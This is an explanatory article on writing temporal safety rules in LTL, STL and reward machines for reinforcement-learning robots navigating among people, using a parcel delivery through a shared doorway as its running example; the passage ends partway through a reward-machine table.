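# Formal specification of temporal safety rules for reinforcement learning robots among people

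## Why robots among people need rules about sequences

Social navigation is the branch of robotics that deals with mobile robots moving among people in places such as hospitals, airports and shopping centres. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) traces it to RHINO and MINERVA, two robots that guided museum visitors in the late 1990s. Many research groups now train such robots by reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward.

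A robot can avoid every collision and still move in ways that people find inappropriate, which is why *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) calls collision avoidance necessary but insufficient. Several of the likely complaints concern order or duration, for example that the robot went through a door ahead of someone who was already on the way, stayed close beside someone for half a minute, or went to the delivery point before fetching anything. A temporal rule covers what the robot does over a stretch of time, and a formal specification states the rule exactly enough for a program to check a run of the robot against it.

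### What the robot learns from

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (where the robot and the people are and how fast they move), a set of actions (such as a forward speed and a turning rate), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, a number the robot receives after each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A policy is the learned rule that picks the robot's next action from what it observes. In practice the robot observes only part of the state, because its sensors have a limited range and people block its view of one another.

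Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return, as defined in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). The return is the sum of all future rewards, and discounting multiplies each reward by a factor, usually a little below one, for every step until it arrives, so earlier rewards count for more. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used a factor of 0.9 and scaled the discounting by elapsed time and the robot's preferred speed. For a robot that prefers one metre per second, a goal reached in four seconds is worth about a third less than one reached immediately.

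### The usual reward for crowds

Chen and colleagues reused a reward from earlier work: 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and a penalty that grows from 0 to 0.1 per step as the gap to the nearest person shrinks from 0.2 m to 0. *COLSON* (2025) used the same reward seven years later. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) use a closely related reward to train JESSI, which steers a robot directly from laser scans. One step lasts 0.25 s, and the whole reward is as follows.

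| What the step brings | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot touches a person | −0.5 |
| The robot touches an obstacle | −0.05 |
| The gap to the nearest person is under 0.2 m | minus half the shortfall in metres, times 0.25 |
| The robot reaches the goal | 1 |
| None of these | 0 |
| Added at every step | a bonus for progress towards the goal (weight 0.03) and a penalty for fast turning (weight 0.0075) |

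The closeness penalty is very small. At a gap of 0.1 m it is 0.0125 per step, or 0.05 per second. Even a robot almost touching someone would take ten seconds to accumulate penalties equal to the reward for reaching one goal, before discounting. At 0.3 m there is no penalty.

The robot is careful mostly because of the collision penalty and because the simulated pedestrians cannot see it during training. They never step aside, so the policy has to do all the avoiding. In tests that mixed nine kinds of scene, including a door crossing that was not in training, the version of JESSI with the best spacing of the three reached its goal in 94.2% of episodes, hit nobody, and kept more than half a metre from everyone for 90.1% of the way. But none of the eight measures that Van Der Meer and colleagues report for these tests records who went through the door first.

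Other designers have included more social norms in the reward. *SINRL* (2025) penalizes the robot at each step for entering someone's personal space and for moving at a different speed from theirs. Soualhi and colleagues model a field of discomfort around each person and reward the robot according to the change in that discomfort since the previous step. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) applies a penalty of 0.25 whenever the robot is on the wrong side of the pedestrians under a keep-left or keep-right rule. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) comes closest to courtesy at a doorway, with a term in the per-step reward that encourages the robot to yield when a pedestrian crosses its path. Its heaviest collision penalty applies when the robot could see the pedestrian ahead, had a reward signal to stop, and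 kept driving.

Such terms are enough for a rule that concerns a single moment, such as keeping left or staying half a metre away. Problems arise with rules where earlier events determine whether the robot has complied.

### A parcel and a doorway

Suppose a robot collects a parcel in one room, passes through a doorway that people also use, and delivers the parcel in the next room. We can describe what matters in this task with six propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the present moment.

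| Proposition | True at a step when |
|---|---|
| conflict | a person is about to use the doorway |
| inside | the robot is in the doorway |
| cleared | that person has left the doorway |
| close | a person is nearer than 0.8 m |
| parcel | the robot collects the parcel |
| delivered | the robot completes its drop-off at the delivery point |

The building's owner might want the robot to follow three rules. When a person is about to use the doorway, the robot stays out until that person has left it. The robot never stays close to anyone for longer than a set time. It collects the parcel before it makes the drop-off.

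At each step, a labelling function uses sensor data or simulator state to determine which of the six propositions are true. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) also calls this symbol grounding. Each run produces a sequence of sets of true propositions, called a trace. Because the rules apply to traces rather than to raw positions or laser readings, how well they work depends on how accurate the labels are.

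Some of the six labels are much harder for the robot to determine than others. It needs only its own position and a map for "inside", but for "conflict" it must guess what somebody is going to do. "Cleared" is also difficult, because the robot must recognise the person who leaves the doorway as the one who was about to use it. JESSI's perception module can't do this alone, since it detects people in each situation without following their identity over time. Van Der Meer and colleagues also found that the module sometimes failed to recognise people who were standing still, as a person would be after stopping to let a robot go first.

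The table compares two runs. Each row covers several quarter-second steps, and nobody comes within 0.8 m of the robot in either run.

| Robot waits | True | Robot cuts in | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| It collects the parcel | parcel | It collects the parcel | parcel |
| A person heads for the doorway | conflict | A person heads for the doorway | conflict |
| The person walks through | none | The robot drives at the opening and the person stops | none |
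| The person leaves the doorway | cleared | The robot enters | inside |
| The robot enters | inside | It makes the drop-off | delivered |
| It makes the drop-off | delivered | | |

Under the JESSI reward, both runs earn the full 1 for reaching the goal and lose nothing for collisions or closeness. The robot that cuts in reaches the goal sooner, so the rude run earns slightly more after discounting.

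A penalty on every step at which "inside" and "conflict" are both true would never apply in the run above. By the time the robot is in the doorway, its pushing has made the person give up, so a labelling function that judges intentions by movement no longer detects anyone about to use the door, and "conflict" is false. A yielding term like the one in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* would do better, since it could penalise the robot while it drives towards the opening. But that penalty would probably end when the person stops, and whether it outweighs the time saved depends on coefficients that the designer has to tune.

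Even a more detailed description of the present cannot always show whether the robot has followed the rule. Suppose the robot is in the doorway and a woman stands still two metres behind it. She may have come through from the other room while the robot waited, then stopped to read a message. Or she may have been walking towards the doorway when the robot drove in ahead of her. The positions and speeds are the same in both cases, so a reward computed from them must be the same, but the rule treats the cases differently. JESSI's policy takes in the last five laser scans, which gives it a short memory, but this does little to help. The reward has no memory, and training does not encourage the policy to use its own for this purpose.

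### Adding memory to the state

In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove described this problem in *Rewarding Behaviors*, using the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody had asked for it. They called such rewards non-Markovian because they depend on the history and not just on the current state. Ordinary training methods go wrong predictably on these rewards. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that a robot whose state does not record open requests may learn to always make coffee or never make it, depending on how often people ask and how much the coffee costs. In the doorway example, the robot would presumably learn to always pause at the door or never pause there.

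More generally, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks, no reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state is adequate. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each. Every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states, much as one might let a robot take a short cut at either of two doors but not at both. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good and optimal also makes the forbidden one optimal.

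The example is weaker than it looks, because a reward can still rank the three acceptable policies above the bad one if the three need not be equally good. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds that a designer cannot tell from such a counterexample which other tasks are affected, and works out exact conditions for three further classes of task. For the doorway, the simpler argument above is enough, because the same state can follow two histories that call for different verdicts.

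Bacchus and colleagues describe how to fix this by adding variables to the state that record the relevant history. They warn that finding good variables by hand takes considerable cleverness, especially if the enlarged state space is to stay small. A finite automaton records this history systematically. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. Some states may be marked as accepting, which means that the automaton accepts any input sequence that ends in one of them.

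Three states are enough for the yielding rule: "free", "wait" and "broken". The automaton starts in "free" and moves to "wait" when "conflict" becomes true. It returns to "free" when "cleared" becomes true, but if "inside" becomes true first, it moves to "broken" and stays there. "Free" and "wait" are the accepting states. If the robot waits, the automaton is back in "free" before the robot enters, but if the robot cuts in, the automaton is still in "wait" when the robot enters, and the run ends in "broken". The same propositions are true at both entries, and only the automaton's state differs.

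If the robot's state includes the automaton's state, the reward can depend on both and is Markovian again. Researchers call the combined model the product, and standard learning algorithms work on it without modification. This is the main attraction of reward machines, which are automata that output the rewards themselves. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into a Markovian one.

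### Rules that can be broken and goals that can be put off

Unlike a failure to deliver, a violation of the yielding rule happens at a definite step, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines safety properties by this feature. One of its examples, from computing, is first-come-first-served, which is very nearly the doorway rule. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls the part of the trace up to the violation a bad prefix. In the run where the robot cuts in, the bad prefix ends when the robot enters.

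A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, as in "the robot eventually delivers the parcel". No finite run can violate this requirement, because the robot could still deliver the parcel later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a rule might require that the robot stay out of the doorway until the person has left, which is a safety property, and that the person eventually leave, which is a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns the delivery requirement into a safety property, since a finite run can then violate it.

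The distinction matters in practice because a robot that never leaves its corner satisfies every rule about yielding and about the order of fetching and delivering. Something similar happened when Van Der Meer and colleagues compared JESSI with other methods, including the Dynamic Window Approach, a classic planner that scores possible speeds by clearance and heading. In the nine-scene test, that planner hit no person or obstacle and would have ranked first on violations alone, but it ran out of time in 32.1% of episodes.

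### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims that a robot obeys such rules rest on very different kinds of evidence. Writing a rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, defines what the rule forbids but does not show whether any particular robot obeys it. A proof establishes what follows from a model's assumptions, and it applies to a real corridor only as far as those assumptions hold there. Simulation experiments measure how often a trained policy broke the rule among programmed pedestrians. Exhaustive checking covers every possible run of a model, including rare ones, but only works if the model is small enough to search. Statistics on recorded pedestrian movement use data from real people and can yield error bounds, provided that future pedestrians move like the recorded ones, who may never have met the robot. Learning how people respond to a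 robot that waits or pushes in requires user studies and robots in public places. The setting matters as well as the method. The coffee-delivery example of Toro Icarte and colleagues takes place in a grid world, where the robot moves from square to square with no other people present, and other work on temporal rules uses driving simulators or one-dimensional control tasks. Success in these settings is a reason to try a method at a doorway, but whether it works with people walking through remains an open question.

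## Writing yielding and distance rules as formulas

The rule "Let people through first" doesn't specify when the robot's duty begins and ends, or what the robot must avoid in between. A formula in a temporal logic specifies all three. Researchers who write rules for robots mostly use linear temporal logic (LTL), which works with propositions and steps, and signal temporal logic (STL), which works with measured quantities and seconds.

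### Linear temporal logic

The smallest LTL formulas are single propositions, such as "inside". Larger ones combine them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which puts road rules into LTL, also uses the temporal operators next, until, always and eventually. The table also includes weak until, a variant of until that the doorway rule needs. The letters φ and ψ stand for any formula.

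| Formula | Name | True at a step when | If the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at the following step | false at the last step |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later step | φ must come true before the end |
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later step | φ must hold up to the last step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | ψ must come true before the end |
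| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true from now on | φ may simply hold up to the last step |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. Operators can nest, so G(conflict → F cleared) means that whenever someone is about to use the doorway, somebody leaves it at that step or later.

Standard LTL is defined over infinite traces. A robot's run ends with a delivery, a time-out or a flat battery, so many researchers use a finite-trace version, often written LTLf, whose operators have the meanings in the last column. The change matters most for liveness properties such as "F delivered", which is false under LTLf if the run ends without a drop-off.

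Some formulas change meaning in less obvious ways when traces are finite. Over infinite traces, G F ¬close means that the robot is clear of people infinitely often. On a finite trace, it is true exactly when nobody is close at the last step, because the inner F has no later step to refer to there. A robot could therefore crowd someone at every step but the last and still comply. A rule against staying close for too long needs an explicit time limit, which is easier to write in STL.

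### Yielding and fetching

The yielding rule from the doorway example becomes

G((conflict ∧ ¬inside) → (¬inside W cleared)).

Whenever a person is about to use the doorway and the robot is outside it, the robot must stay out until the person has left. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* splits each rule into a premise and a conclusion and puts the exceptions in the premise. The ¬inside before the arrow is such an exception. It exempts a robot that is already in the doorway when the person arrives.

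Like the three-state automaton, the formula distinguishes a robot that waits from one that cuts in. Once "conflict" triggers the duty to yield, the formula is false if "inside" becomes true before "cleared" does, even if "conflict" is no longer true by then.

Replacing W with ordinary until (U) would add the requirement that "cleared" eventually comes true, because φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ. Only the person can meet that requirement. If someone stops in the doorway to take a phone call and the run ends there, the robot violates the U version even though it only waited. Training with U would therefore penalise the robot for what pedestrians do.

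The choice between W and U also decides whether the rule is a safety property. The version with W is a safety property because every violation is complete when the robot enters. The version with U is also false if the robot waits forever for a person who never leaves. No finite prefix of that trace establishes the violation, so this version is not a safety property.

The rule about order is F(parcel ∧ F delivered). It requires the robot to collect the parcel at some step and complete the drop-off at that step or later. A robot that first makes an empty drop-off, then fetches the parcel and delivers it, also satisfies this formula. Forbidding the empty drop-off takes a separate safety property, ¬delivered W parcel. A robot that never moves satisfies that property, so the designer probably wants both formulas.

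### Awkward cases at the door

The yielding formula works on the two runs for which it was written. Other situations show what it leaves out.

If the robot is already in the doorway when a person approaches, the premise is false, so the robot may carry on. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a similar principle for road traffic, that right of way "is given, not taken", so a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction. The exception seems right, but the formula doesn't require the robot to leave. The robot could stay in the doorway indefinitely without breaking the rule, so the designer needs another rule that gives it a few seconds to get out. If it backs out while the person is still waiting, the premise becomes true and the robot has to stay out until that person has gone through, which is the desired behavior.

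A person who stands still in the doorway causes two problems. If the robot was outside when the person approached, it has to wait for as long as the person stands there, so it obeys the yielding rule but never delivers. If the person was already standing in the doorway when the robot arrived, "conflict" is false because it covers only people who are about to use the doorway, and the yielding rule permits the robot to drive in. Widening "conflict" to include anyone already in the doorway prevents this.

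Two people who arrive in turn expose a fault that is harder to see.

| What happens | True |
|---|---|
| The first person heads for the doorway | conflict |
| The first person steps in and the second comes up behind | conflict |
| The second person steps in behind the first | none |
| The first person leaves the doorway | cleared |
| The robot enters while the second person is still inside | inside |

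The trace satisfies the formula. Both people triggered the duty to stay out, but a single "cleared" ended it for both. If the second person had still been approaching after the first one left, "conflict" would have triggered the duty again, so the fault appears only when people follow each other closely. Giving each person their own propositions and their own copy of the rule fixes it. The labelling function then has to track each person's identity over time, and automata built from the longer formula are larger.

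The hardest case is a person who turns back before reaching the door. "Conflict" becomes false, "cleared" never becomes true, and the robot has to stay out for the rest of the run. Ending the duty as soon as "conflict" is false would again let a robot escape it by driving at the opening until the person stops. The robot could also enter while the person is walking through, since "conflict" is false then too. The designer wants a condition that separates people who give way voluntarily from people whom the robot has stopped.

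*A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), a set of test scenarios for robots among people, offers one such condition in a crossing where both sides stop and the person waves the robot on. At the door, the rule would become ¬inside W (cleared ∨ waved), provided the robot can recognise the gesture. At another crossing, the robot may continue once the person is out of sight, which would also let it proceed if the person turned back and walked away.

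In that benchmark's doorway scenario, the robot must wait outside only if the person reaches the door first, whereas the formula makes it wait for anyone about to use the doorway, even if the robot got there earlier. Neither rule covers how the robot approaches, so a robot that rushes to the threshold and stops there satisfies both. In the benchmark's scenario where a robot and a person walk towards each other, the robot should yield early to avoid intimidating the person. A designer who wants the same behaviour at the door has to add a rule about the approach.

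### Distances and deadlines

STL replaces propositions with comparisons on measured signals, such as gap ≥ 0.8, where gap is the distance to a person in metres. Each temporal operator has an interval in seconds, counted from now. F[0,2](gap ≥ 0.8) means that the gap is at least 0.8 m at some moment in the next two seconds, and G[0,2](gap ≥ 0.8) means that it is at least that large throughout. *CBF-Based Motion Planning for Socially Responsible Robot Navigation Guaranteeing STL Specification* (2024), which uses STL for robots among people, defines both operators from until (U), with F[a,b] φ as shorthand for true U[a,b] φ and G[a,b] φ for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ.

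Definitions of until differ slightly. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires φ to hold up to, but not including, the moment ψ comes true, while *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) also requires φ to hold at that moment. At the door, the stricter definition forbids the robot to enter at the same step as the person leaves. With quarter-second steps, this hardly matters for courtesy, but a monitor and a training program that use different definitions will occasionally give different results for the same run.

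The rule about never staying close for too long becomes

G F[0,2](gap ≥ 0.8),

where G covers the whole run. In every window of two seconds, the gap reaches 0.8 m at least once. The formula is false exactly when the gap stays below 0.8 m for a full window. At four samples per second, each window contains nine samples, counting both ends. An LTL version would have to list them one by one: not close now, or not close at the next step, and so on up to the eighth step ahead.

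Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, use a rule of the same shape for a flying robot that must leave grass within five seconds of entering it. They point out that it permits frequent short excursions and penalises long ones. Similarly, a robot near a person could stay 10 cm away for almost two seconds, retreat to 0.8 m for an instant and come back, repeating this indefinitely without violating the formula. A second rule that sets a smaller minimum distance at all times, such as G(gap ≥ 0.3), prevents these close approaches.

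If the formula uses the gap to the nearest person, a stream of people who each pass close by for half a second can keep that gap below 0.8 m for a full window, and the robot breaks the rule without having lingered near anyone. The owner's rule was about staying close to one person, so here too the faithful version has a separate copy of the formula for each person.

### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict is the same whether a robot misses the required distance by a centimetre or by half a metre. STL therefore has a second semantics that gives each formula a number, its robustness. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) and Jagabathula and colleagues give rules for computing it that follow the structure of the formula.

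| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| gap ≥ 0.8 | gap minus 0.8 |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ in the interval |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ in the interval |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each moment in the interval, the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value up to then; the result is the largest of these |

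The operator *always* works like a long "and" over time, and *eventually* works like a long "or". Suppose the robot measures gaps of 1.1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 m, one every 0.25 s. The window is half a second so that it fits within these four samples.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Gap minus 0.8 | Largest value in the next 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | window runs past the data |
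| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.1 | window runs past the data |

The strict rule, "always at least 0.8 m", scores −0.2, the smallest value in the third column, which means the robot broke it by 20 cm. The lenient rule, "0.8 m reached within every 0.5 s", evaluated at the first two samples, scores 0.1, the smaller of 0.3 and 0.1, so the robot kept it with 10 cm to spare.

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it doesn't. A score of zero is inconclusive, as *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) notes, because the formula and its negation then both score zero. The size of the score also gives a margin for measurement error. With a score of 0.1, errors of less than 10 cm in all the measured gaps could not have changed the result.

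This property helps with imperfect sensors. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) monitor rules for boats without assuming exact positions. They compute the lowest and highest robustness over all states the other vessel might reach, and carry both bounds through the formula. In the doorway example, suppose each gap measurement is accurate only to within 15 cm. The strict rule then scores between −0.35 and −0.05, so the robot has certainly broken it. The lenient rule scores between −0.05 and 0.25, so the robot may or may not have kept it.

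Taking minimums also has drawbacks. Only the worst moment counts, so under the strict rule a robot that stays at 0.6 m for the whole second scores −0.2, the same as the one that dipped there briefly. The minimum can also compare numbers in different units. For example, the yielding rule might combine the robot's distance from the doorway in metres with a condition on its heading in degrees, and the smaller number is not necessarily the more serious shortfall. Dietrich and colleagues divide distances by the vessel's maximum speed and scale speeds and angles similarly, which turns all the scores into times.

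### Give-way rules on roads and at sea

Lawmakers and engineers have dealt with the doorway's questions for much longer in traffic, and several groups have turned traffic rules into formulas. A give-way rule has a trigger that starts the duty, the duty itself, and a release that ends it. The table compares the doorway formula with rule 170 of the UK Highway Code, on junctions, and with three rules from the international collision regulations for ships (COLREGS). The version of rule 170 comes from *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), and the versions of the ship rules come from *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024).

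| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | a person is about to use the doorway and the robot is outside | stay out | the person has left the doorway |
| Road, rule 170 | the car is watching the junction and a road user has started to cross | give way | none in the formula |
| Sea, crossing | another ship approaches from the right on a collision course, and this will last at least the reaction time | turn clearly to the right before a deadline | the ships are no longer on a collision course, by a later deadline |
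| Sea, right of way | the ship is the one that must keep its course | do not turn | the ship no longer has this role |
| Sea, emergency | the ship could hit the other one if it keeps its course and speed | emergency manoeuvre | the other ship is behind, moving away and far enough off |

The road formula has the form "always, if watching and crossing, then give way". The predicate "give way" contains all the detail about time, and somebody still has to define it. Read on its own, the formula also requires nothing of a car that fails to watch. The doorway formula has the same weakness, because a robot whose labelling function misses the approaching person satisfies it by default.

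The sea rules are much closer to what a robot at a door would need. The crossing rule applies only to an encounter that will persist, which Krasowski and Althoff check by predicting both ships' motion at constant course and speed over the reaction time. In the version by Dietrich and colleagues, for vessels of 1.0 and 2.6 m, the predicted encounter must last from 1.0 to 2.5 s ahead. "Conflict" has no such requirement, so if the labelling function mislabels one person's glance at the door as an approach, the robot must wait for "cleared" to become true, which never happens.

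Ships also get time to react. The crossing rule allows the reaction time plus the duration of one manoeuvre for the turn, and the collision risk must be gone one manoeuvre duration later. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses three give-way rules adapted from Krasowski and Althoff, with similar time limits, as specifications for a learning ship. The doorway formula allows no time to react, so if "conflict" becomes true when a robot moving at 1 m/s is 10 cm from the threshold, the robot cannot stop in time and breaks the rule even though it did nothing wrong.

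The turn at sea must also be large enough for the other crew to recognise it as giving way. Someone approaching a door likewise has to see that the robot is waiting, and a robot that stops a hand's breadth outside the doorway doesn't make that obvious. The ship with right of way must hold its course and speed so that the other can plan around it, but the doorway rule doesn't require this of either the person or the robot.

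Krasowski and Althoff write the sea rule for the ship with right of way as G(keep → (no turning U ¬keep)), where "keep" means that the ship has this role. The release condition is the negation of the trigger, so the formula requires that the ship never turn while it has this role and, if U is the ordinary until, that the role eventually end. This duty needs no memory of earlier steps, but the yielding rule does because its release is an event that can come long after the trigger has become false.

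Some of the regulations could not be written as formulas. In an emergency, the ship must manoeuvre to minimise the risk of collision, but the COLREGS don't specify what this means. Krasowski and Althoff designed an emergency controller for this case and acknowledge that they cannot verify that it minimises risk. Designers would face a similar problem if a building owner asked for a "considerate" robot.

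The COLREGS also don't cover encounters between more than two ships adequately. A ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another, and the regulations don't settle which duty takes priority, so Krasowski and Althoff consider only pairs. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) handles several ships by giving each one three robustness scores for every other vessel, for avoiding collision, giving way and holding course. Two people arriving at a door are an easier case because the robot has the same duty to both, to stay out, and can always do that. Its duties would conflict if, for example, it were already in the doorway and had to move forward for the person behind it and stay back for the person in front.

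### When the rules conflict

When the person stands still in the doorway, the owner's rules conflict even without a crowd, because the robot cannot both stay out and deliver. The designer therefore has to decide which violation is less serious. The general approach is called minimum-violation planning, in which the planner chooses an available run that breaks the rules least, considering more important rules first.

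Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that one rule can rank above another, two rules can have equal rank, or two rules can be incomparable, with no ranking between them. Its rules include keeping clear of pedestrians, staying in lane and reaching the goal. Krasowski and Althoff also use a rulebook, in which the emergency rule comes first, the three give-way rules share the next rank, and the duty to hold course comes last.

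A plausible rulebook for the parcel robot would rank avoiding contact first, then yielding, then distance, then delivery. With the person standing in the doorway, entering would violate a rule ranked above delivery. Under strict priority, no amount of delay can justify that, so the robot waits for as long as the person stands there. A designer who finds this unacceptable can add a release condition to the yielding rule, for example that the person has stood still for thirty seconds and the robot has asked to pass. Ranking delivery above yielding would be a worse solution, because it would also allow the robot to cut in on people who are walking.

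*Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (Wang, Ike and colleagues, 2025) presents a ranking specifically for robots among people. In its system, NaviWM, a language model chooses the robot's actions by working through a fixed chain of logical steps. The designers specified four conditions: the robot keeps a distance that suits what each person is doing, such as walking or talking; keeps a general minimum distance from everyone; touches no one; and finishes on time. When the robot cannot meet them all, it falls back through four levels.

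| Level | Distance suited to activity | Minimum distance | No contact | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | required | required | required | required |
| 2 | required | dropped | required | required |
| 3 | dropped | required | required | required |
| 4 | dropped | dropped | required | required |

Wang and colleagues join the four levels with "or". The resulting formula is no stricter than level 4, because any action that satisfies any of the other levels also satisfies level 4. The preference for considerate behaviour comes entirely from the order in which the system tries the levels, which the formula does not include. A program that checked finished runs against the formula alone would pass a robot that always went straight to level 4.

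NaviWM's time limit applies at every level, which is the opposite of the parcel robot's rulebook. If somebody blocks the doorway and time is running out, NaviWM's levels allow the robot to squeeze past at any distance short of contact but never to be late. The conditions also constrain distances at each moment and don't specify whose turn it is. User studies would be needed to find out whether people would accept either ranking.

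### Formulas from language models and demonstrations

Specialists wrote all the formulas so far, and a building owner is unlikely to write one. Sakano and colleagues translate their robot's rules by hand and assume the translation is correct, but even experts make mistakes. Jagabathula and colleagues, for example, define until correctly but swap its two parts in their formula for its robustness. Applied to ¬inside U cleared, that formula would measure whether the person keeps leaving until the robot is outside.

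Language models can translate rules into formulas automatically, and Ye and colleagues measured how often the result is right. They assembled 28,880 English and Chinese requirements from six engineering fields, including robotics, each paired with an STL formula. They also trained a small model, ReasonSTL, to reason in steps and leave arithmetic and unit conversion to separate tools. The table gives the share of correct English translations. The first column includes only formulas that match the reference exactly, ignoring harmless differences in the order of terms. For the second column, human judges read 100 randomly chosen cases and also accepted other formulas with the same meaning.

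| Model | Exact match | Correct according to judges |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |

Exact matching is unfair to the general models, which often write a correct formula in a different form, so the judges' figures are the better measure. With 100 cases, the differences among those figures are too small to be meaningful. On a further test of about 200 requirements that people had written without templates, the same three models scored between 51% and 54%. A simpler version of ReasonSTL scored much higher, 81%, on an older benchmark with more uniform sentences.

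About half the translations are therefore wrong, and incorrect numbers explain few of the errors. When Ye and colleagues ignored thresholds, time limits and signal names and compared only the arrangement of operators, ReasonSTL's exact matches in English rose from 51% to just 56%. Its remaining errors came mainly from ambiguous events and from signals that it named differently from the reference. "Rises above" can refer to the moment of crossing a threshold or to the whole time spent above it. The doorway rule is similarly ambiguous, since "until the person has left" could become W or U, and "when someone approaches" could mean the first step of the approach or all of it. The benchmark covers general engineering requirements rather than rules for crowds, so the error rate at a doorway could be higher or lower. Someone who understands the formula should test it on awkward traces before a robot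 learns from it.

The rule can also be inferred from behaviour instead of from its wording. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, observe what an expert does and which propositions are true, but not the expert's rewards. They look for pairs of histories after which the expert acts differently in the same environment state. If an experienced operator holds the robot at the threshold after "conflict" but drives in from the same spot after "conflict" and then "cleared", the two histories must lead to different states of the inferred automaton, called a reward machine. A solver then searches for the smallest reward machine that separates the histories in every such pair.

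Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers the true machine, up to differences that never affect the expert's behaviour, if the expert's policy is known for all histories up to a certain finite length. A limited number of demonstrations gives only an estimate of the policy, so some pairs will be wrong. They therefore use a solver that can leave some constraints unsatisfied. Their examples are grid and block worlds, a robot arm and recordings of mice, and none involves pedestrians. The guarantee also covers only situations the expert encountered. If nobody stood still in the doorway during the demonstrations, the learned machine may treat that case in any way.

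## What has been proved about reward machines

A formula is true or false of a whole run, but a learning robot needs a reward after every step. Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, turn rules about sequences into such rewards. Standard algorithms provably find the best policy for a given machine, at least in small models. Other proofs show that the best policy for the machine may still break the rule, and that for rules without a time limit, no fixed amount of training guarantees a nearly optimal policy.

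### The parts of a reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine by five parts.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | a finite set of states |
| u₀ | the state in U where every run starts |
| F | the terminal states, which end the run |
| δᵤ | the transition function, which gives the next state for each state in U and each set of true propositions |
| δᵣ | the reward function |

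When action a takes the robot from state s to state s′, the labelling function L returns the set of true propositions, L(s, a, s′). A reward machine in state u then moves to state δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and outputs a reward.

In a simple reward machine, the reward is a number that depends only on the machine state u and which propositions are true. The general version gives each machine state its own reward function of s, a and s′. A designer could therefore keep JESSI's penalties for collisions and closeness in every machine state and add rewards that depend on the stage of the task. A machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward, so the usual crowd rewards are a special case.

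### Six states for the doorway

The machine combines the "free" and "wait" states of the yielding automaton with a record of whether the robot has collected the parcel. This gives four states, and the terminal states "delivered" and "violated" bring the total to six. The machine starts in "no parcel, free". The table shows the next state for each event, and a dash means the machine stays in its current state.

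| State | parcel | conflict, robot outside | cleared | inside | delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no parcel, free | parcel, free | no parcel, must wait | – | – | violated |
| no parcel, must wait | parcel, must wait | – | no parcel, free | violated | violated |
| parcel, free | – | parcel, must wait | – | – | delivered |
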